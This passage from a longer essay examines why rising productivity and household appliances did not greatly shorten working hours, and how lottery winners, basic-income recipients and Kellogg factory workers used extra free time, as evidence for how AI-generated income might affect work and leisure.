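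*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people aged 15 to 64 worldwide worked an average of about 2,100 hours a year in 1800, not counting housework, and work about 1,300 now. Output per hour rose about 24-fold over that period, so each 1 per cent rise in productivity went with a fall of about 0.15 per cent in hours. If that relationship continued, productivity would have to rise nearly 700-fold to reduce a forty-hour week to fifteen hours.

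Andreescu and colleagues warn that higher productivity does not automatically shorten working hours. Most of the reduction in hours came between 1860 and 1980, when trade unions and workers' parties were growing and pressing for it. They call their estimate a "political" elasticity, meaning that higher productivity made shorter hours possible but people still had to organise to get them.

*How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), a newer study by the economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez, reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It uses surveys of workers from 160 countries, which contain 97 per cent of the world's population, and finds no evidence that people of prime working age, defined as 20 to 59, work less as their countries develop. Men's hours fall and women's rise, and in many places the two changes cancel out. A summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Variation in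 Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025), gives the global average for this age group as 30.6 hours a week, including people without jobs.

Younger and older people do work much less in richer countries. Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and pensions, because a country's income no longer predicts hours at those ages once they account for school attendance and pension coverage. Labour law seems to matter for everyone else. The NBER summary reports that working hours are about 20 per cent lower in countries with the strictest workplace rules, such as France, than in countries with none. Countries with high taxes on labour also tend to have shorter hours, but *Global Working Hours*, the paper being summarised, finds that this link disappears after adjusting for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs.

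Gethin and Saez say that Keynes and today's AI enthusiasts are "entirely wrong" to expect people to work less as technology advances. Their data show that growth does not automatically reduce hours, but they do not show that growth is irrelevant. A poor country that wants universal secondary schools and pensions will struggle to pay for them. Gethin and Saez adjust for schools and pensions, which removes from their analysis two of the main ways a richer country can turn its wealth into less work. Voters may also demand shorter hours partly because they have become richer, so it is hard to separate the effects of wealth and political demand by comparing countries.

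These studies conflict less than they seem to. Boppart and Krusell include teenagers and older workers, whose hours fell most, and look mainly at rich countries, where Gethin and Saez also find some decline. All three studies leave out cooking, cleaning and caring for children, so none measures leisure directly. A study described by the Future of Work Hub added up paid and unpaid work using time diaries from 16 democracies, and found that the total had stayed roughly constant for five decades.

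The importance of schools, pensions and labour law suggests that people will not get more free time merely because AI lets machines produce more. Somebody has to decide to give it to them, as governments did when they introduced pensions.

### How Americans spend their leisure now

The latest American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025. People aged 15 and over had 5.2 hours of leisure a day on average, and half of it went to television. The averages, in minutes a day, differ a good deal between groups:

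| Activity | Everyone | Employed | Not employed | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leisure | 310 | 250 | 400 | 443 |
| Television | 157 | 119 | 214 | 266 |
| Games and computer use | 37 | 32 | 46 | 29 |
| Socialising | 35 | 32 | 39 | 34 |
| Reading | 16 | 11 | 24 | 37 |
| Sport and exercise | 20 | 19 | 23 | 16 |

Since 2015, average daily time spent on games and computer use has risen from 25 minutes to 37, while time spent socialising has fallen from 41 minutes to 35. The share of people who socialised at all on a given day fell from 38 to 30 per cent. These changes do not show that people replaced socialising with screen time, since the averages would look the same if some people started gaming and others stopped socialising.

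People with more leisure spend most of the extra time watching television. Americans without jobs have two and a half hours more leisure a day than those with jobs. They watch over an hour and a half more television, but spend only seven more minutes socialising. People aged 75 and over have 7.4 hours of leisure a day, the most of any age group, and socialise no more than average.

This partly supports the idea that entertainment would absorb time freed by AI, but it compares different people. Many people without jobs are old or ill, and their friends may be at work during the day. A healthy forty-year-old whose friends all had Fridays off might use the time quite differently.

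The survey also understates phone use, because it leaves out most of what people do alongside their main activity. It groups social media with board games and other computer use, and it counts texting and video calls separately from socialising, which covers only meetings in person.

The 2025 figures also lack diaries for 30 September to 11 November, because the federal government shutdown stopped all interviews from 1 October to 12 November. The bureau gave extra weight to diaries from the rest of the quarter to make up for this. It cannot measure how the gap affected the results, though it notes that earlier years showed little difference between seasons. The gap makes small changes from 2024 less reliable, but it matters less for a comparison across ten years.

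### Why higher wages did not shorten the week

Economists usually explain Keynes's mistake by separating two effects of a pay rise. A better-paid person can afford more free time (the income effect), but each free hour costs her more in lost earnings (the substitution effect). Keynes expected the income effect to be much larger. In the United States since 1900, the two seem to have nearly cancelled out.

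Keynes may have been misled by the people around him. Econlib quotes this explanation from the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, who wrote in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of essays on the forecast. English gentlemen lived on land and investments and had little earning power, so getting richer made leisure easier to afford, and they lost little income by taking a day off. Most people who have become richer since then did so through higher wages, which also increased the income they lost by taking a day off.

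A small model shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on her spending (c) and how much she works (h):

satisfaction = log(c) − h²/2

The logarithm means that each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before. The other term means that each extra hour of work is harder to bear than the last. Her spending comes from her wage (w) and any unearned income (N):

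c = wh + N

She should add hours until the benefit of a little more work equals its cost. A little more work brings in w, and each unit of spending is worth 1/c to her, so the benefit is w/c. The cost is h. She therefore chooses h so that:

w / (wh + N) = h

If she has no unearned income, the left side becomes w/(wh), the wages cancel, and h is 1 whatever her wage. If her wage doubles, an hour of work brings in twice as much money, but each dollar is worth half as much to her, so she has no reason to change her hours.

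Unearned income changes this, because it makes each dollar worth less to her without making an hour of work pay any better. Solving the equation gives:

h = (−N + √(N² + 4w²)) / 2w

If h = 1 stands for a forty-hour week, the results are:

| Wage (w) | Unearned income (N) | Work (h) | Hours a week | Spending (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 25 | 1.6 |
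| 1 | 3 | 0.30 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.62 | 25 | 16.2 |

Someone with a wage of 10 and no unearned income can spend almost exactly as much as someone with a wage of 1 and an unearned income of 10, but the first works forty hours a week and the second works four.

Income from AI profits could therefore cut working hours even though a century of rising wages did not, but only if it grew faster than wages. In this model, hours depend only on the ratio of unearned income to wages, so the worker puts in the same twenty-five hours when both are 10 as when both are 1. In Restrepo's economy, wages level off while income from computing keeps growing, so the ratio would rise without limit if everyone got a share of that income. For her to work Keynes's fifteen hours, her unearned income would have to be about 2.3 times what she could earn in a full-time job.

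The worker's hours would also depend on how a government paid out AI profits. She would go on working forty hours if it used the money to top up wages, but she would work less if it paid the same amount as a dividend to everyone, whether or not they worked.

The model's central result depends on the logarithm. Economists often choose a function like this because it keeps hours constant as wages rise, which roughly matches the post-war United States. If −1/c replaces log(c), hours fall by about a fifth each time wages double. Andreescu and colleagues' long-run estimate lies between the two versions, with hours falling by about a tenth for each doubling of productivity. The model also assumes that people choose their own hours, but many employers offer only a forty-hour week.

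The history of retirement fits the prediction about unearned income. As pensions spread, market work among Americans aged 65 and over fell from 19.3 hours a week in 1900 to 4.2 in 2005. But pension rules often encourage people to stop working, and age and poor health also play a part. Lottery winners provide a better test, because a prize raises someone's income without changing their wage or age.

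### New wants, rivalry, better jobs and inequality

The income and substitution effects describe how people respond to higher pay, but they don't explain why people still wanted more money after becoming so much richer. At the productivity of the mid-2000s, Americans could have matched the output per adult of 1930 by working about four and a half hours a week each, instead of the 24.5 they worked then, but almost nobody chose to do so.

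New products probably explain a good deal of why working hours did not collapse anywhere. Trammell's point about Mongolian yurts applies here too, since people in 1930 could not have wanted antibiotics, cheap flights or air conditioning in every room. But new products do not explain why the French work so much less than Americans, since both can buy much the same products.

People may also work to keep up with each other, as Keynes recognised. In the model above, suppose a person loses half a unit of satisfaction for each unit that other people gain from their own spending:

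satisfaction = log(c) − ½ log(average c) − h²/2

A worker with no unearned income still works forty hours, because she cannot change what others spend. But if everyone could agree to cut back together, they would all do best at about twenty-eight hours. This would help explain why laws and union agreements seem to reduce hours where individual choice does not. It would also mean that many people work longer than they would like to if others cut back too. But the figure of one half is an assumption, and nobody can work out the true number from data on hours.

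Another possibility is that work has become more pleasant. Ramey and Francis suspect that the average office worker enjoys the job more than a factory worker did in 1900. If so, the income effect may have been stronger than it looks, because better jobs offset part of it. Americans in the 1985 survey rated paid work above housework and only a little below watching television, which scored 7.8. That fits the idea, but researchers would need similar ratings from 1900 to test it. Leisure has improved too, and cheaper entertainment should have drawn people away from work.

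Inequality could explain the pattern if most workers never got enough of the gains to afford shorter hours. But the simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the evidence on education. Wages rose faster for educated Americans, who could best have afforded more free time, yet educated men ended up with less of it. In 2025, full-time workers who earned more than $2,020 a week had 3.7 hours of leisure a day, while those who earned $840 or less had 4.2. A strong substitution effect would produce this result, because well-paid people give up more income when they take time off. But some of the extra leisure at the bottom was involuntary. In Aguiar and Hurst's draft, men without jobs gained about twelve hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while men with jobs gained fewer than four.

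Inequality of ownership is likely to matter more in an AI economy than inequality of pay. Suppose that wages in the original model are 1 and AI generates an average unearned income of 3 per person. If everyone receives an equal share, everyone works about twelve hours a week. If all of it goes to owners who make up a tenth of the population, they work a little over an hour a week and everyone else still works forty. The average is then thirty-six hours, and finding enough to do is mainly a problem for the rich, as it was in Keynes's England.

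## What happened to the hours that household appliances saved?

In 1890 about a quarter of American homes had running water, and none had central heating. The average household carried about seven tons of coal and 9,000 gallons of water around the home each year (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, *Engines of Liberation*, 2005). By 1960 most homes had running water, electricity and a vacuum cleaner.

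This makes housework the closest historical test of whether labour-saving machines leave people idle. Full-time housewives had no boss to give them new tasks when a machine took over an old one, and no extra pay for working longer. If machines alone could create free time, these women should have been the first to gain it.

### A week that did not get shorter

The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974) that American women without jobs spent as much time on housework as such women had about fifty years earlier. Her figures for the earlier period came from studies that the US government funded under the Purnell Act of 1925, in which more than 3,000 housewives, most of them on farms or in small towns, recorded everything they did for seven days.

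Ramey (2008), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century*, went back to the same studies and found that housewives in nearly all of them averaged between 47 and 57 hours a week. In 1965 the figure was 51.8. The total had hardly moved, but the work had changed:

| Hours a week | Farm housewives, 1920s | Town housewives, 1920s | Housewives, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
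| Cleaning and upkeep | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothes | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after people | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| Shopping, managing, travel, other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Housewives in 1965 spent nearly eight hours a week less on food, cleaning and clothes than town housewives had in the 1920s, but over seven hours more on looking after people, shopping and running the household.

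The table helps resolve a dispute about Vanek's finding. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, analysed many of the original diaries, which had turned up in the National Archives, and concluded that she was wrong because cooking and cleaning had declined over a long period and childcare and shopping had only partly offset the decline. They attributed most of the change to behaviour, including the use of labour-saving machines, rather than to smaller families or women's employment. But their comparison covers 85 years, including 1965 to 1975, when Ramey's figures show housewives' total hours falling by about eight a week. Vanek seems to have been right about total hours up to the mid-1960s. She was wrong about the chores that the machines were built to do, and her claim about the total was already becoming outdated when she published it.

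Some researchers have argued that appliances make no difference to the time spent on housework. In a 1920s study from Oregon, women with electricity and plumbing spent as long on housework as women without them. In Mississippi in 1943, black and white homemakers both averaged about 53 hours of housework a week, although only two of the 39 poorest black households had a kitchen sink. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman compared Australian households in 1997 and also found no saving. *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work* (2004), a reply to them, objected that comparing different households is a poor way to tell how any one household changes over time. A family with a big house and three children has more reason to buy a washing machine, and would have more washing to do with or without one. Poor families also managed without appliances partly by living in fewer rooms, buying their bread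 and putting up with more dirt.

### Why the laundry still took six hours

Laundry is the clearest example of a chore that appliances sped up without reducing the weekly hours spent on it. In 1945–46 American officials timed a farm wife, Mrs Verett, before and after she got electricity. Her time fell from about four hours to 41 minutes for washing a 38-pound load, and from four and a half hours to an hour and three-quarters for ironing it. Her old method already included a petrol-driven washer, so the saving over a washboard would have been larger. Yet the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, in *Less Work For Mother?* (Invention & Technology), gives the average time spent on laundry as 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

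These figures are consistent with the fall in time spent on clothes, because that category also includes sewing and mending. Women largely stopped making clothes but spent as much time as before washing them.

Cowan's best-known explanation, set out at length in *More Work for Mother* (1983), is that standards rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so someone had to wash and iron the whole shirt. Housewives began changing both sheets each week instead of moving the top one to the bottom. Teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of only at weekends. Cowan estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. By Mrs Verett's timings, washing and ironing three and a half times as much would have been enough to use up all the time saved.

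NBER's *Where Did All the Leisure Go?* (2007) quotes the feminist writer Betty Friedan's remark that "housewifery expands to fill the time available". If she was right, housewives in the 1950s did the extra washing partly to fill empty hours, and had a mild form of the problem Keynes predicted. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has a less gloomy explanation. He argues that families had learned about germs and nutrition, and wanted cleaner homes because they expected to be healthier in them.

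Some evidence supports Mokyr. Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, compared rural counties that got electricity at different times and found that electrification accounted for 15 to 19 per cent of the fall in rural infant mortality over those thirty years. Refrigerators and pumped water must have contributed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of extra washing, but it is hard to dismiss all the new housework as busywork.

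Cowan's second explanation is that housewives lost their help. In the early twentieth century, many families, including some very poor ones, paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial steam laundry. Once a family could buy a washing machine, paying for laundry every week seemed extravagant, since the housewife's own work was unpaid. The machine therefore reduced the laundress's hours but increased the housewife's. The number of servants also fell, from 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households grew by a fifth. Ramey estimates that servants worked eight hours a week for the average household in 1900 and only one by 1950. That loss is large enough to offset much of the time the machines saved, although it fell mainly on families who could afford servants.

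Cowan also argues that the new technology removed the chores of men and children but left those of women. On washday, a husband or son had often chopped the wood and carried the water. With gas and a tap, the housewife could do the whole job herself. The diaries support this explanation less than the other two, at least for the twentieth century. Husbands in the 1920s studies did only two or three hours of housework a week, so they had little left to hand over to their wives. Schoolchildren's housework stayed at roughly three to six hours a week from the 1920s to the 1990s. If there was a large transfer, most of it probably happened earlier.

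The car shifted work from shops to housewives. Grocers, bakers and even doctors used to come to the door. Once housewives could drive, these businesses stopped delivering and left the travelling to customers. Cowan cites an expert's estimate from 1974 that women spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours a week in the 1920s.

### Who did the housework

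Housewives were only part of the population, so Ramey also estimated housework for everyone else:

| Hours of home production a week | 1900 | 1965 | 1975 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married women without jobs, 18–64 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 43.5 | 44.6 |
| Employed women, 18–64 | 14.3 | 26.8 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| All women, 18–64 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 29.3 |
| All men, 18–64 | 3.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
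| Everyone, including children and the old | 16.4 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 18.5 |

Women's housework fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another twelve by 2005, while men's rose by thirteen over the century. Employed women did little housework in 1900 because most were single and lived with their families or in boarding houses, where someone else cooked.

Ramey estimated housewives' hours before 1965 by working out from the Oregon diaries how housework varied with education and the number and age of children, then applying the result to census data. This method assumes that appliances had no effect, but its 1960 estimate of 52.5 hours for married women without jobs is very close to the 51.8 recorded in the national survey in 1965.

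Most of the later fall in housework came between 1965 and 1975, after the main appliances had spread. Among housewives with similar families, time spent on clothes care fell by three hours a week, and time spent on cooking and washing-up fell by two. Ramey wonders whether frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester saved more time than the washing machine and the vacuum cleaner had. The contraceptive pill and the women's movement are other possible causes, and she leaves the question open. If frozen dinners and polyester were responsible, it may be because they removed tasks such as cooking from scratch and ironing, while earlier machines had only made tasks quicker.

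### Did appliances send women out to work?

Greenwood and colleagues give a more hopeful account, in which appliances freed women to take jobs. They modeled households that choose when to buy appliances and whether the wife should take a paid job. In their simulation, better household technology alone accounts for 28 points of a 51-percentage-point rise in the percentage of women in the workforce. The narrowing gender pay gap alone accounts for ten.

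They support this by claiming that the average household's weekly housework fell from 58 hours in 1900 to 18 in 1975. Ramey found two mistakes behind the economist Stanley Lebergott's early figures, on which such claims rely. One source was a study of sixty Pennsylvania families, in which the housewife worked 56 hours a week and servants and relatives did another 46. Lebergott accidentally used the table for the whole household. His other source was the social activist Charlotte Perkins Gilman, who had made up her numbers for a hypothetical example.

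Ramey also questions the theory. In her own simple model, a household combines appliances and its own time to produce meals, clean clothes and so on. The result depends on how readily it replaces time with appliances, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of appliances, the household uses 2 per cent more appliances for each hour of housework. Solving the model gives:

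hours of housework = H × (1 − s)

Here H is a constant and s is the share of appliances in the total cost of housework, with the household's own time valued at the wage it could earn. Between 1900 and 2005, wages rose about 61-fold relative to appliance prices. Suppose a household starts with 27 hours of housework a week and appliances make up a tenth of the cost. After a 61-fold change, the model gives:

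| Elasticity of substitution | Hours of housework a week |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 28.6 |
| 1 | 27.0 |
| 1.5 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 |

Ramey's rough estimate for the United States is 0.8, which would mean that cheaper appliances slightly increased housework. She calls it only suggestive. Leisure is the same in every row because the model's household has no unearned income, so it puts all the time it saves on housework into paid work.

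Most other studies estimate a smaller effect of appliances on women's employment than Greenwood and colleagues do. Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez-Cabrera (2026), in *Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation*, studied Peru, where import prices of refrigerators and washing machines fell by about 70 per cent relative to average income after the country opened to trade. They estimate that this drew 2.2 per cent of women into the workforce, about a tenth of the total rise since 1993. Cavalcanti and Tavares, in *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, put the share at 10 to 15 per cent for Britain between 1975 and 1999.

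In Peruvian time diaries from 2010, women with a refrigerator or washing machine spent 5.9 hours a day on chores, compared with 6.8 for those without, and averaged 0.6 hours more paid work. If the appliances caused both differences, two-thirds of the saved time went to paid work, but women with jobs can also more easily afford appliances.

Bose, Jain and Walker, writing for Ideas for India, conclude that household appliances were a result of women's liberation in the United States, not a cause of it. They looked at counties where factories opened during the Second World War and drew women into work. Where women's employment rose by about six percentage points, appliance ownership later rose by about seven. This suggests they are right, though a new factory could also have raised men's pay and helped families buy refrigerators that way.

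Lugauer, León and Coen-Pirani tried to avoid this problem for the 1960s. They predicted whether a wife owned an appliance from how many single women in her state owned one, because single women's employment had not risen. They still found that appliances helped bring wives into the workforce. In *Household Technology* (2007), Cardia found that women's employment in the 1940s rose with the spread of indoor plumbing but not with the spread of refrigerators, which makes sense if carrying water had been the bigger burden.

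Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, argues that electricity also created jobs for skilled women, and that this explains a quarter of the rise in women's participation in the labour force between 1880 and 1940. There were fewer such jobs on farms. Lewis and Severnini (2017), in *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, compared counties as new power plants opened nearby, and found little short-run effect on work outside agriculture. Citing Lewis's research, they say that women used the time saved on chores for other work in the home, which improved their children's health. They also estimate that the average rural household would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income to get electricity, so people can evidently value a machine very highly without getting any more free time from it.

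### What decided where the time went

Saved hours went into higher standards, other duties, paid work or leisure, and the split depended on conditions that AI might change.

Higher standards absorbed time because people still had to sort, load, hang and fold the extra washing. Mrs Verett's machines cut her time per load to a little under a third, so washing three and a half times as much would have cancelled the saving. If a machine needed only a hundredth of the human time, a family would have to want a hundred times as much clean laundry to cancel the saving, and if it needed none, higher standards would take no extra time. This is the main reason to doubt that the same thing would happen again, though it could with cheaper, partial automation that leaves people to check and correct the results.

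Much the same applies to tasks that shops passed on to customers. Driverless vans could bring back home delivery, and household robots could do the work laundresses once did. Businesses might still leave customers the tasks that only customers can do, such as deciding what they want and complaining about missing orders.

Time spent on childcare is less likely to shrink. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, reports that American parents began spending much more time on it in the 1990s, especially those with college degrees. She and Garey Ramey think that growing competition for places at good colleges explains part of this, because they found no such rise among college-educated parents in Canada, where admissions are less competitive. An AI tutor would not end this competition, since each family could still gain by doing more than its neighbours. Parents might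 have less reason to compete if a good degree no longer led to a good job, but many would still want to spend time with their children for its own sake.

Paid work took the largest share of women's saved time. Over the century, women aged 25 to 54 added about 18 hours of paid work a week, almost exactly as much as women aged 18 to 64 cut from their housework. They could do so only because employers wanted to hire them. If AI removed most jobs as well as most chores, the saved time would have to go to leisure or to whatever people still preferred to do for each other.

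## What do people do when they no longer have to work as much?

Lottery winners, people on a guaranteed income, factory workers on short shifts and hereditary aristocrats have all had to work less than most people. None of them lived in an economy where machines did everything, but what they did with their money and time gives some idea of what others might do.

### People who win the lottery

Lotteries are close to a randomized experiment because luck decides who gets the money. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a research review from Google DeepMind, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) report that 85 to 89 per cent of winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working. In 2026 dollars, the average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American ones. The Americans who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. Older winners were more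 likely to retire, while those who found their jobs rewarding or saw work as central to their identity tended to stay.

Many of the winners who kept their jobs used the money to work more flexibly. In a 2005 survey of Swedish winners, reported in *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009), fewer than 12 per cent had quit, about 24 per cent had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16 per cent had shortened their hours. Some did more than one of these, and 62 per cent did none. The leave often lasted only a few weeks at a time, so these winners were in effect taking longer holidays. Those with bigger prizes were much more likely to take leave or cut their hours.

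Lottery winners can keep their jobs and still work less. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare American winners' earnings before and after their win. For every extra $100 of wealth, a household earned about $2.30 less a year. At that rate, a household that won $1 million after tax would earn about $23,000 less a year.

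Golosov and colleagues also estimated how much of the prize a household used each year. They found that each extra dollar of unearned income reduced the household's earnings by about 50 cents and its taxes by 10 cents, leaving it with 60 cents more to spend. The simple model of wages and unearned income also predicts a 50-cent fall in earnings for small sums.

This is a much larger response than the one Chan and colleagues cite, in which winners earn about $11 less for every $100 of unearned income. Golosov and colleagues argue that earlier American studies missed part of the fall in earnings and overstated how much richer the prizes had made people. They got similar results when they used those studies' methods, which supports their explanation. But estimates from Sweden and the Netherlands were still clearly lower on comparable measures, so the American figure may not apply elsewhere.

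Higher-income households reduced their earnings more. For every $100 of extra wealth, households in the top quarter of incomes before the win earned $3.10 less a year, compared with $1.30 less in the bottom quarter. This is partly because a surgeon who takes a day off loses more pay than a cleaner who does. But the top quarter also put more of their unearned income toward working less than toward extra spending, while the bottom quarter mostly spent it.

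Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* reports that most Swedish winners still had a significant part of their money ten years later. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that studies poverty, both winners and their spouses worked less after a win, but the winners cut back more. This suggests that couples did not simply pool their money, because then it should not have mattered which of them had bought the ticket.

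All these lottery studies may understate how much people would cut their hours in an AI economy, because only the winner gets rich. Her friends are still at work during much of her free time, and people may think it odd that she isn't. Both would be less of a problem if everyone received an AI dividend at once.

### A thousand dollars a month

Most people could not expect an AI dividend as large as a lottery jackpot. A recent American trial tested smaller, regular payments, partly with AI in mind. University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* reports that OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments through the organisation OpenResearch. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman has often said that people may need some form of basic income as AI takes their jobs.

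*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty line. A randomly chosen 1,000 received $1,000 a month for three years, starting in November 2020, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent, and recipients could spend it however they liked.

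People who received $1,000 worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group, a fall of around 5 per cent, and were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

Vivalt and colleagues also asked people to keep a time diary on a phone app for one random weekday and one random weekend day each month. Most of the freed time went to leisure, travel other than commuting, and miscellaneous activities. Leisure gained the most, although neither solitary nor social leisure rose by enough to rule out chance. The researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement. People did not spend significantly more time with their friends or children. Among the changes in whom they spent time with, a drop in time with their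 boss came closest to statistical significance.

This is some of the best evidence that people spend freed hours on leisure, because it comes from a randomised experiment with time diaries. But 1.4 hours a week is only twelve minutes a day. Someone might spend an extra twelve minutes a day on the sofa and still want to do something more ambitious with an extra forty hours a week.

Unlike the Swedish lottery winners, recipients reduced their hours mostly by going without a job rather than by working a shorter week. Among American lottery winners, going without a job accounted for only about half of the response. Low-paid jobs often have fixed hours, and 44 per cent of the participants who had jobs when the trial began said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours. Some recipients may have wanted a four-day week but could only choose between five days and none. The payments also lengthened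 the average spell without a job from 7.8 months to 8.6.

The averages may hide differences between groups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the payments led single parents to work 2.8 hours a week less, with no statistically significant change among other recipients. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CBPP, reports that recipients in their twenties worked a little under two hours a week less and put most of that time into education, while recipients aged 30 to 40 were no less likely to have a job. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant rise in completed years of education, even among people in their twenties, though it is plausible that younger people would use the money to study. They warn that most of their estimates for smaller groups are too imprecise to show a real difference from the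 whole sample.

Campaigners for cash payments draw a more positive conclusion from other programmes. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 American pilots and reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes it compared. But the review combines randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. In Vivalt's trial, incomes rose in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Someone looking only at the people who received $1,000 could have concluded that the money helped them earn more, when they earned less than they would have without it.

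The recipients also knew the money would stop after three years. The effect on work grew during the trial but seemed to shrink near the end, when recipients were doing more to find jobs. A permanent payment could have a larger effect, since recipients wouldn't need to keep a career going for when the money stopped.

### Kellogg's six-hour day

Workers at the Kellogg's cereal factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, got more free time without first getting more money. On 1 December 1930, the company's founder, W. K. Kellogg, replaced three eight-hour shifts with four six-hour ones so that the factory could employ more people during the Depression. The historian Benjamin Hunnicutt later interviewed and surveyed hundreds of people about the scheme and summarised his findings for the Context Institute.

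The US Women's Bureau sent researchers to the factory in 1932, while most workers could still remember the old hours. Best (1933), in *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work*, reported on their interviews with 434 women, without naming the company. The shorter shifts gave each woman twelve more free hours a week. These were the main uses they reported:

| Main use of the extra time | Number of women |
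|---|---|
| Home duties | 224 |
| Home duties and recreation | 69 |
| Recreation | 49 |
| Rest | 41 |
| Study or a new pursuit | 16 |

Some women took longer over the same housework, while others preserved more food, started gardens or did washing they used to send out. Doing their own washing took work away from laundresses, as washing machines also did. One woman could now do her housework in the morning and go out with her husband in the evening for the first time in twelve years. Others played tennis, swam or went for drives, and one was learning to fly. Only five women took other paid work.

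How a woman used the time depended largely on whether she was married. About 55 per cent of married women gave home duties as their main reason for preferring the shorter day, compared with 4 per cent of single women. Over half the women at the factory were married, and nearly all of those ran their own homes. For them, the six-hour day mostly made it easier to combine factory work with housework.

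The timing of the free hours also mattered. The afternoon shift was the most popular because it left the morning and evening free. More than half of the women who disliked the six-hour day worked evenings or nights, and one of them said there was little to do with an extra hour after midnight.

Even so, 77 per cent of the women who had worked both schedules and stated a preference chose six hours, although most were earning less. The company had raised hourly pay by 25 per cent in two steps, so six hours now paid as much as seven and a half had before, but it had also ended the extra pay for evening and night work. Hunnicutt writes that total wages returned to their old level in the second year, but among the 196 women whose payroll records Best could compare, 77 per cent earned less in April 1932 than in September 1930, and nearly half had lost at least a tenth of their earnings. The Depression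 may have made the lower pay easier to accept, since some women felt that everyone was taking pay cuts and that they were at least getting time off in return.

Nobody did a similar survey of the men. Hunnicutt says they voted three to one for six hours in the 1930s and 1940s, but many later changed their minds. Half of the men were working eight hours by 1947, according to Love Your Work's *Kellogg's 6-Hour Day*, a podcaster's summary of Hunnicutt's book. Hunnicutt thinks many of them hadn't known what to do with themselves after a short shift and disliked spending more time at home, where their wives gave them chores. Men often told him they had taken second jobs while on six hours, although only 35 per cent ever had.

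The six-hour day was phased out over four decades. The factory went back to eight hours during the Second World War, and in 1945 and 1946 the workers voted three to one to return to six. But management insisted that anyone who wanted longer hours should be able to work them, and over the next two decades more and more departments voted for eight. From 1957 into the 1980s, about a quarter of the workforce remained on six hours, and after 1960 most of them were women. In 1984 the company threatened to move most of the factory's jobs to other cities unless the remaining departments gave up the six-hour day. They voted to give it up that December, and held a mock funeral for it.

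Hunnicutt blames a change in culture. He argues that managers and senior male workers came to treat work as the centre of life and to mock short hours as something for women and "sissies". He also thinks free time became less attractive as television replaced activities such as playing on company sports teams. The economist Robert Whaples, quoted in The Week's *What happened to the six-hour workday?*, puts more weight on the workers themselves, especially the men, who "seem to have changed their tastes".

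Management also had financial reasons to dislike the six-hour day. A factory with four shifts needs a third more workers than one with three. If each worker gets the same pension and insurance regardless of hours, the company's spending on these benefits also rises by a third. Kellogg's tried to reduce benefits in line with hours, but the union pushed for increases. The union also demanded overtime pay after six hours.

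Hunnicutt's claim that culture mattered more than economic necessity therefore seems too strong. *Love Your Work* objects that he never compared the men's earnings with their cost of living, so he could not know how badly they needed the extra pay. The 1984 vote is also weak evidence of what workers wanted, because they voted under threat of losing their jobs. Hunnicutt's earlier article, *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day* (1992), argues more modestly that the loss of business support helped end the movement for shorter hours.

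### Shorter hours by law and by experiment

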